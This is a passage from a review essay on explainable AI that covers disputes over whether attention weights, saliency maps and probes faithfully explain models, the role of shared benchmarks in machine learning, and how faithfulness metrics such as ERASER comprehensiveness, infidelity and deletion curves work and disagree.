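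The comparison with the known motifs is more damaging. On one of the models, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of each method's highest-scoring stretch overlapped the true motif. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method. For SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, the overlap was close to zero for nearly all sequences.

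Those failures could occur even if the explanations were faithful, because the model may have learned to recognise the unusual mix of letters without detecting the motif. Zhou and colleagues also masked the highest-scored positions, and for these two proteins the predictions hardly changed. This could mean that the explanations were bad, or that the model relies on the overall mix, so that no small set of positions matters much. Either way, a biologist who used the heatmap to find a binding site would look in the wrong place.

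Few papers in the field would have revealed this. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract information from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and a manual check of 100 papers found 98% agreement. They report that 86% of the papers used a single explanation method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and under 3% tested them in a laboratory. Most presented one to three successes and did not report how many cases the researchers had examined. Even for the hardest proteins, some sequences gave a good match, so a paper could show three convincing examples from a method that usually fails.

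Mathematical guarantees don't settle which method to trust. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study preferred integrated gradients because it satisfies certain axioms, or formal conditions. But Zhou and colleagues argue that such conditions concern matters like whether the scores sum to the right total, and that methods that satisfy good axioms still contradict each other.

### The dispute over attention

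The argument about attention weights shows how a disagreement over goals can continue after the experiments meant to settle it. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. On film reviews, the attention weights had an average rank correlation of about 0.37 with the gradient. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. They suspect that in the recurrent network, each word's internal representation also contains information about neighbouring words. A high weight on "waste" might then reflect the whole phrase "what a waste of time".

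For the second condition, they shuffled the weights at random and recorded the change in output. On the review containing that phrase, the median change was 0.006. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found weights that were almost maximally different. An exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

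Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace had set them by hand for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so there are 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to preserve. That makes an alternative easy to find, but finding one doesn't show that any trained model would use those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

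In their own tests, they forced the model to weight every word equally, and its score on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1). They concluded that such datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then gave the attention weights from the original model, a recurrent network, to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. So the recurrent network's weights carried some information about which words matter that was useful to a different model.

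Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs while using different attention. This is a fairer version of the original search, because one set of learned parameters must work for every text. The imitation succeeded on several datasets, including film reviews, although the alternative attention weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. But when they gave strongly divergent weights from such a network to the simpler model, its score on film reviews dropped to 0.700.

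| Test | What attention must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other importance scores (Jain and Wallace) | Rank words in a similar order | Mostly weak agreement |
| Alternative weights (Jain and Wallace) | Have no very different rival that gives the same output | Rivals are common |
| Equal weights (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | Improve the model's predictions | Depends on the dataset |
| Transfer to a simpler model (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | Help more than the rival weights do | Passes on three of four datasets |

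These results are compatible. Attention weights can contain useful information about which words matter without being the unique reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of what was responsible for the output, and an alternative set of weights is a serious problem for that purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for uniqueness is well defined under that definition of explanation, and they confirm that alternative weights exist for some tasks. They conclude that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

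That could have ended the argument, but *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still described the question as contentious. Four years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues called it a longstanding dispute and blamed the lack of an agreed meaning of faithfulness. The exchange produced better experiments than the field had before, but despite careful work by both sides, practitioners still had no shared rule for when they may rely on attention.

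### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Some explanation methods have stayed in use because nobody ran a test they could fail. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed a simple test for saliency maps, which are heatmaps over images. A network stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a heatmap explains what the network learned, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the heatmap. For a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient explanation is *w*₁ and *w*₂, so new weights give a new explanation.

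Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights either cumulatively, layer after layer until none of the training was left, or in one layer at a time. As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, they also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was no connection between image and label to learn. Two methods that had done well on other measures, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced heatmaps that depended on neither the weights nor the training data. If a heatmap outlines the bird in a photograph even when the network is untrained, the outline is weak evidence that a trained network has found the bird.

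Researchers have disputed this test too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Its heatmaps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. Failing the check therefore doesn't rule out a method for every use, but it does mean that a sensible-looking heatmap on the original images was no evidence about what the network had learned.

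*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the same worry about research on the insides of models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

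The paper looks for similar false findings in probing, where researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents that property. The proposed control is to repeat the whole procedure on many copies of the network with random weights and count how many do at least as well as the real one. The *p*-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of copies plus one. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

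The researchers applied this control to BERT, a language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, which would usually count as a finding, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies significantly. Probes on a random network can do well because the network still receives the words, and a probe can learn by itself what those words indicate.

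Some results hold up under the control. In another language model, a probe could recover part of a place's location from the representation of its name before any further processing. Random layers made the location harder to recover, and the probe did clearly better with the trained model's final layers than with random ones. The model had therefore added something, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

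Besides comparison with random networks, the paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. They would report what they are explaining, how uncertain they are, how they measured error, and whether another explanation fits equally well.

More data can't always settle that last point. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's output on every input, and so does a circuit with only B, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves the two tied. Researchers have to run a different kind of test, such as forcing A to 0. The network still works because of B, but the circuit with only A fails. Forcing B to 0 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, so only the circuit with both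 components matches the network in every test.

The paper acknowledges that its proposal is not meant for exploratory work or for studies of what people understand from an explanation. It also acknowledges that researchers could still pick the questions that favour their preferred explanation, although they would have to do so openly.

### What practitioners do

If researchers can't say which explanations are good, users are unlikely to know either. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of the 34 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The respondents named 40 methods in all, 16 of them for feature attribution.

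Respondents mostly chose methods for convenience. They could give several reasons, and 18 picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. To check the results, 15 compared them with expert knowledge and 12 used a quantitative metric. Eight did not check at all, and five of those expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their existing beliefs.

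Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said they hadn't helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The survey is weak evidence for the broader claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Everyone in the sample had used explanation methods, so it can't show how many people ignore them, and about 70% of the respondents were academics. The most direct evidence is that 13 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing workflow. The survey does suggest that many users can't tell whether explanations are really helping them or only seem to.

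*From Insights to Actions* (2024) investigated the influence of explanation research on other researchers in natural language processing, using data from the ACL and EMNLP conferences and a survey of researchers. Citations are an imperfect measure of this influence, because a researcher can cite a finding about a model's internals as background without building anything differently.

### How much of this is legitimate variety?

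Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that the spread of methods may partly reflect differences between tasks, which answers some of the complaints well. Sixteen attribution techniques among 24 people need not be a failure if those people wanted different things. The plain gradient measures sensitivity and gradient-times-input measures contribution, so they should disagree. Much of the dispute over attention is also resolved once each side says what it wants from an explanation.

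The reply that different methods serve different tasks is less convincing for the people who had to choose between them. If it were right, users should be able to say which method suits which task. Krishna and colleagues' participants all looked at predictions from the same model and answered the same question, and many of them chose by reputation or intuition. In the later survey, eight of the 34 participants said they had not known which method to choose.

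Different tasks also can't excuse the genomics results, because every method had the same task and the database contained the answer. They can't excuse explanations that fit an untrained network as well as a trained one either, since those are useless to anyone who wants to know what a model has learned. These failures have more to do with missing controls and selective reporting than with disagreement about purpose. Researchers could add an untrained network to their experiments without agreeing on what explanations are for. That would eliminate some bad explanations, but researchers would still need a way to rank the rest.

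## Why might common metrics unite the field?

Many researchers hope that a common metric would supply this ranking, even if people never agree on what an explanation is. This hope comes from the rest of machine learning, where *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) calls benchmarks the keystone of the community.

Common metrics might unite the field by making methods from rival schools comparable, since everyone would test on the same data with the same formula. Weak ideas would then fail early and in public. Researchers who have never met could build on whatever scored best without adopting its inventors' outlook, and newcomers could see from a table of scores what counts as progress. All of this happened in speech recognition in the late 1980s.

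### How a shared test changed speech recognition

For decades, the American defence research agency DARPA gave large grants to a few AI laboratories and asked for little in return. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded, so they relied on how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember judging demonstrations by whether a machine had done the same thing before. These methods worked while the field was small enough that everybody knew each other.

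Speech recognition had a particularly bad name. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funding was weak for most of the next 15 years. In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a way to show what the agency was getting for its money, later known as the common task framework:

1. DARPA chooses a task and a measure, in this case the share of words that a system transcribes correctly.
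2. Each team runs its system on recordings that it has never seen.
3. The best score wins the grant, but every team has to share its methods.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely different sequences of sounds and words are. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who cared about theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach decisively beat hand-written rules.

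Word accuracy was a crude measure because it ignored how much a word mattered to the sentence. Mishearing "not" counted no more than mishearing "the". Yet Koch and Peterson conclude that it settled a dispute that qualitative debate had not. I think it helped that neither team had written the test, because the losers couldn't claim that their rivals had picked the measure to look good, even if they thought it was a poor one.

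The score was only part of what united researchers, however. DARPA also had money to award when money was scarce, and it required the winners to disclose their methods. Explanation research has no funder with that much influence, so a metric there would have to attract researchers by itself.

### Tests without a sponsor

Benchmarks show that common metrics can unite a field. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student, David Aha, put several datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers fitted their models on one part of the data and ranked them by their performance on the rest. By the early 2000s, language research had grown too large for people to follow through their acquaintances, and some interviewees in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* saw benchmarks as a replacement for those personal networks.

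The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images with an annual contest in recognising what they show. Neural networks were out of fashion in the 2000s because they were slow and hard to train. In 2012 a network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, but it ran on graphics cards and had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Research on neural networks grew sharply the following year, as Koch and Peterson show, and researchers switched to them without needing a theory of why AlexNet worked.

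### What explanation research is missing

People who design image classifiers can find out within days whether a new idea improves a classifier's score. They can get by with weak statistics and bad intuitions because they will soon discover most of their mistakes from the score. Nobody has a comparable score for how well we understand a network. When researchers adopt the fast, informal habits of machine learning without such a score, a wrong interpretation can go unnoticed for years.

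Räuker, Ho and colleagues (*Toward Transparent AI*, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and called the state of the research "largely unproductive". They wanted more benchmarking and more work on diagnosing and debugging models, to give engineers usable tools. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also points to the lack of pressure to beat a benchmark.

A shared score would address several of the problems from the previous section. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' study chose between contradictory explanations by reputation and intuition, which is roughly how DARPA's managers once chose between speech systems. Three attractive heatmaps in a genomics paper would be less persuasive if readers could look up how the same method performed on thousands of sequences. A method that gives the same heatmaps for trained and untrained networks would score badly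 on any benchmark that included an untrained network.

### The condition a metric has to meet

A shared metric can also unite a field around the wrong goal. Hsia and colleagues therefore consider a benchmark useful only if serious efforts to raise the score bring about the improvement people wanted. The metric doesn't have to capture everything that matters. ImageNet accuracy leaves out a good deal, but nobody could raise it much without real advances in computer vision.

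Translation is a more striking example, because its metrics are so rough. They count how many words and phrases a machine's translation shares with a human one. If the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat", then "the cat is on the mat" shares five of its six words. "A cat was sitting on the rug" shares only three of seven, though many readers would find it no worse. Hsia and colleagues call one such measure, ROUGE, a weak proxy for translation quality, and still credit the effort to raise it with revolutionising the field. (Translation researchers have more often used BLEU, which works on a similar principle.)

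They also reject the idea that people who optimise a metric within the rules are merely gaming it, since a benchmark exists to inspire that effort. This helps in thinking about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. People will optimise any popular metric, so we should judge a metric by what they have to do to score well on it. Hsia and colleagues reject two current sets of explanation metrics by this standard, because they raised the scores without improving the explanations.

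They take some comfort from research on privacy, where people proposed many formal definitions and criticised each one before arriving at differential privacy. A well-known earlier definition, *k*-anonymity, requires each person in a published table to share their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. Suppose a hospital's table includes five men of the same age and postcode, all of whom have cancer. The table satisfies the definition for *k* = 5, but anyone who knows that their neighbour is one of the five learns his diagnosis.

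Differential privacy instead sets a condition on the procedure that produces the published results. If two databases differ only in one person's record, the probability that the procedure gives a result in any particular set may be at most *e*^ε times as high for one database as for the other. A smaller ε means more privacy.

A survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question shows how this works. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes say "yes" with probability 0.75, and the others do so with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little about the person who gave it. But the researchers can estimate the share *p* of people whose true answer is yes, because the expected share of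 "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5*p*.

This definition meets Hsia and colleagues' condition well, because the only way to lower ε is to make the results depend less on any one person. It also works because it covers less than the everyday word "privacy" does. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part, but differential privacy doesn't count that as a breach. In their own field, Hsia and colleagues think "explanation" may be hopelessly broad, but they hope someone will find a similarly rigorous measure for one useful notion of which words matter.

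Privacy research found a good definition after several failed ones, but that doesn't guarantee that explanation research will. Privacy researchers could refute a definition by learning a real person's secret from data that satisfied it, and everyone agreed that this was a failure. Researchers who disagree about what an explanation is for may not agree on what counts as a failure.

### Benchmarks without right answers

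In the speech contest, people could listen to a recording and write down the correct words. Explanations usually have no correct answer to check against. Freiesleben and König say that without one, a benchmark that a team builds around its own method becomes "advertisement space".

A common benchmark would solve part of this problem, because the advertising depends on each team choosing its own test. But even a neutral committee has to choose some formula, and without right answers the formula may favour one family of methods. Hsia and colleagues note that many methods find important words by removing parts of the text and seeing how the output changes. A metric that also removes words will tend to favour these methods, whether or not their explanations are more faithful.

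Freiesleben and König see two ways forward. Researchers could give up on benchmarks and assess explanations more qualitatively, or they could first choose a purpose for the explanations. If the purpose is debugging, for example, they can plant a fault in a model and see which methods help people find it.

A benchmark of planted faults can include only the kinds of fault its designers have thought of, whereas Räuker and colleagues value interpretability largely because it lets people search a model for flaws in an open-ended way. Researchers can check explanations against a model they have forced to work in a known way, but that model may not resemble one that anyone would deploy, and if they train it normally, they no longer know the right answer. I think such benchmarks can still rule methods out, at least, because a method that can't find a planted fault is unlikely to find one that nobody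 suspects.

### Would a common score narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson think benchmarks made AI research both very productive and very narrow. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with growing a single crop. Their estimates of publication rates from 1993 to 2018 show that work on neural networks started growing rapidly in 2013, while work on other kinds of model stagnated. They attribute this partly to career incentives, because if a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method.

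A single score also changes which qualities researchers pay attention to. Machine learning papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced those plots. The field also gave up explainability for accuracy, so explanation researchers are partly dealing with the consequences of an earlier common metric. For example, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold effectively solved the task of predicting the shapes of proteins, which biologists had already organised as a contest, but Koch and Peterson report that scientists are no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

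The history of machine learning partly answers the concern that shared benchmarks narrow research. Through the 1990s and 2000s, researchers used benchmarks and still developed several families of model, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Reviewers and theorists cared about more than accuracy then, and limited data and computing power kept the families' performance similar. The field narrowed after large companies found that they could reliably improve accuracy with bigger networks. Benchmarks made that strategy attractive, but researchers had already used them for more than 20 years while developing varied models.

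Explanation research, with its dozens of competing methods, is also far from a monoculture. Koch and Peterson suggest that more benchmarking might even be good for sociology, another field with little consensus on its explanations. They mention that social scientists tried this in 2017 with a prediction contest called Fragile Families, but the machine learning models of the time couldn't overcome the sparse data. So a shared test can show that nobody is making progress, which is useful to know but won't unite researchers around a method.

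Narrowing is still a serious worry if the field adopts only a single metric. If the field rewarded only faithfulness, researchers would have little reason to work on explanations that help an applicant contest a refusal. Separate standards for separate purposes would reduce that risk.

### Flawed benchmarks that worked anyway

Benchmarks have many critics, even where the right answers are known. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms into nine groups. Some are technical, such as poorly documented data and test questions that leak into the training data. Others concern incentives, since companies use benchmark scores to market their models. The review also cites evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer can make a model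 appear safer just by making it more capable. Explanation metrics could have a similar flaw if the scores depended more on the model than on the explanation.

The review shows that the problems with benchmarks occur across many fields and kinds of data. It can't show what proportion of benchmarks are bad, because it deliberately collected works that criticise them.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that no finite dataset can represent an ability as broad as "language understanding". The common task framework began with narrow tasks, but people now treat results on a few datasets as evidence of such general abilities. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but argue that the scores mean less than people claim. The warning applies to any benchmark meant to measure "explanation quality".

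Hardt accepts nearly all of the criticism. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test data locked away, but they put it on the internet and competed over it for years. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

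He argues that they worked anyway because rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the models that do best on ImageNet also tend to do best elsewhere. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

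Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* uses a similar distinction to explain why critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other. Critics object to using a score as a certificate that a model has reached some level, while researchers defend using it as a compass that shows which direction is better. In explanation research, a metric might be good enough for developers to decide which of two methods to improve, but not good enough to assure a court that a particular heatmap is faithful.

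Hardt warns that rankings have become less reliable for language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, so one may rank higher just because its training data included more material like the test. Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, so the order of the top models can depend on which weak models are included.

The same could happen with explanation methods. Suppose method A beats method B on two datasets and loses on a third, and each method gets a point for every rival it beats on each dataset. A leads 2 to 1. Now add two weak methods that lose to both A and B on the first two datasets. On the third, they beat A but lose to B. A then has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B takes the lead although neither method has changed.

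Explanation metrics may therefore not produce the stable rankings that ImageNet did. Researchers would have to check whether different metrics rank the same methods in the same order.

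## How do the main metrics work, and do they agree?

Most faithfulness metrics alter the words or pixels that an explanation marks as important, or all the others, and record how the model's output changes. They differ in how they alter the input and in which output changes they treat as a sign that the explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such differences can reverse the ranking of two explanations of the same output.

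### Removing the highlighted words

For text, the usual starting point is the ERASER benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues modelled it on GLUE, a collection of language tests that had driven rapid progress in language models, and hoped that explanation research would benefit in the same way. Its seven datasets range from single sentences to full scientific articles. (Tokens are words or pieces of words.)

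| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 |
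| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is right | 303 |
| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice question of common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

A method's plausibility score depends on how well its highlights match the passages that people marked, but those people didn't fully agree with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

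DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics for faithfulness. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's confidence in its label for the whole text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale, the words the explanation highlights.

- Comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)
- Sufficiency = *f*(*r*) − *f*(*x*)

In the film review, the confidence is 0.7 on the whole text and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave a confidence of 0.6 (an invented figure), sufficiency would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Higher is better for both metrics. The sign for sufficiency follows Hsia and colleagues; the original benchmark reverses the subtraction, so lower is better.

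Both scores depend on the model's original confidence. At a confidence of 0.7, comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.7 and sufficiency can't exceed 0.3. Higher confidence raises the limit on comprehensiveness and lowers the limit on sufficiency, so it makes little sense to compare the scores of explanations for different models. Hsia and colleagues point out that the sum of the two scores can never exceed 1. When the scores are added, *f*(*x*) cancels out, which leaves the confidence on the highlighted words minus the confidence on the rest.

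Feature attribution scores every word instead of selecting a few, so these metrics need a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results. Their formula for the average also counts the step before any deletion, so it divides by six. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five cut-offs but divides by five. The choice of divisor doesn't affect which method scores highest on comprehensiveness, but dividing by six gives a score one-sixth lower for the same drops in confidence.

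DeYoung and colleagues used the averaged version to compare three attribution methods with random scores. For film reviews they found:

| Method | Match with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | −0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | −0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | −0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | −0.330 |

Attention matched the human marks best. LIME matched them worst of the three real methods but scored best on both faithfulness metrics, so the plausibility and faithfulness metrics ranked the methods differently.

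The two faithfulness metrics also ranked attention and gradients differently on five of the seven datasets. Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven but worse sufficiency on those five. Chance could explain the result on film reviews, where the gaps were tiny and the test set had only 200 reviews, but it is less likely to explain the same pattern on five datasets. On FEVER, gradients had slightly worse sufficiency than random scores (−0.136 against −0.122).

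DeYoung and colleagues called their table a "results board" rather than a leaderboard because they didn't want to privilege any one measure, and they did not claim to have found the best metrics.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words come top. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that takes the size of the scores seriously. It treats an explanation as a set of predictions about how much the output will change when the input changes. If *φ* is the list of scores and *I* is a change to the input, then

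infidelity = the average over *I* of (*I* · *φ* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])²

The product *I* · *φ* is the change that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual change. Lower is better, and a perfect explanation scores 0.

When the change consists of deleting words, the prediction is the sum of the deleted words' scores. In the earlier example, SHAP gave "like" a score of 0.075 and "great" a score of 0.225. Occlusion, a simpler method, deletes one word at a time and uses the drop in confidence as that word's score, which gives 0.05 for "like" and 0.20 for "great".

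| Words deleted | Actual drop | SHAP's prediction | Occlusion's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "like" | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| "great" | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Occlusion has a lower infidelity than SHAP (0 versus 0.0006) if the test deletes only single words. If the test makes all three deletions equally often, SHAP has the lower infidelity, at about 0.0004 versus about 0.0008 for occlusion.

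Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The plain gradient has the lowest possible infidelity when the test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, and occlusion does when the test sets single features to zero. SHAP's scores are optimal when the test removes random groups of features, with most of the weight on very small and very large groups. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues see this as a strength, because researchers can decide which changes matter to them and derive the best explanation for those changes.

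Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity, a perfect score, but is useless. Sensitivity therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers who work on images often use two curves from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). RISE is an explanation method that hides random parts of an image many times and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the model was confident. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted the curves to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility, since a model may recognise a car partly by the road under it.

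The deletion curve shows the model's confidence as pixels disappear, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important. A good heatmap makes the confidence fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels disappears. With straight lines between these points, the area is 0.31. With a worse heatmap, the confidence might fall from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for an area of 0.54.

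The insertion curve instead starts from an image without detail and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. The areas under both curves lie between 0 and 1, but studies don't always calculate them the same way. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies continue until they have changed every pixel, while some stop at 50%, 30% or 3.6%.

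The values that replace missing pixels also matter. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval patch restored on a plain background as a balloon, so they start the insertion curve from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The two curves can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that concentrated heatmaps do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, which explains why RISE leads on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because the test images it produces stay closer to the original. This reason is sensible, but the recommendation also favours the paper's own method. The paper's insertion test started from a black image, so the comparison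 might have come out differently with the blurred image that Petsiuk and colleagues used.

### OpenXAI and other toolkits

By 2022 there were so many metrics that researchers began to collect them in software. Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, offered code for measuring faithfulness and stability. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) criticised Quantus for lacking public leaderboards and fairness measures. Their rival toolkit, *OpenXAI*, has both and covers eleven metrics, six explanation methods, seven real tabular datasets and one synthetic dataset.

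Two of the eleven metrics resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures how much the model's output changes when the highest-scoring features are changed, so higher is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same for all the other features, so lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues describe both metrics as adding random noise to numerical features rather than deleting them, and as ignoring the direction of the change.

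Metrics can disagree about an explanation if one of them ignores the direction in which the model's confidence changes. Suppose an explanation highlights "slow" in a positive review, and deleting the word raises the model's confidence from 0.7 to 0.9. Comprehensiveness would be −0.2, a bad score. A metric that ignores direction would give 0.2, which counts in the explanation's favour, because the word affected the output.

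Another six metrics compare an explanation with a known right answer, using the agreement measures that Krishna and colleagues had devised for comparing explanations with each other. Agarwal and colleagues applied these to logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. On a credit dataset called HELOC, they found:

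| Method | Rank correlation with the right answer | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 |

SHAP looks barely better than chance on PGI, but the metrics probably explain much of this. In logistic regression, the gradient is always proportional to the coefficients. Its perfect score suggests that the coefficients served as the right answer. They measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, whereas SHAP and gradient-times-input measure how much each feature contributed. (Integrated gradients normally measures contribution too, so this version must have left out the usual multiplication by the input.)

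Random noise has the same effect on PGI. In the earlier model, where the score is 2*a* + 0.5*b* with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 4, adding noise to *a* changes the score more than adding the same amount to *b*, so a noise test favours an explanation that ranks *a* first. A deletion test favours one that ranks *b* first, because *b* contributed most of the score. SHAP's poor results therefore don't show that it is a bad method for people who want to know each feature's contribution.

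Known answers are also hard to create. Suppose only features A and B determine the label in a synthetic dataset, but C and D correlate with them. A model might learn to use C and D and still be accurate. A faithful explanation would then name C and D, and the benchmark would score it as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this in their synthetic data by making the features independent within well-separated clusters.

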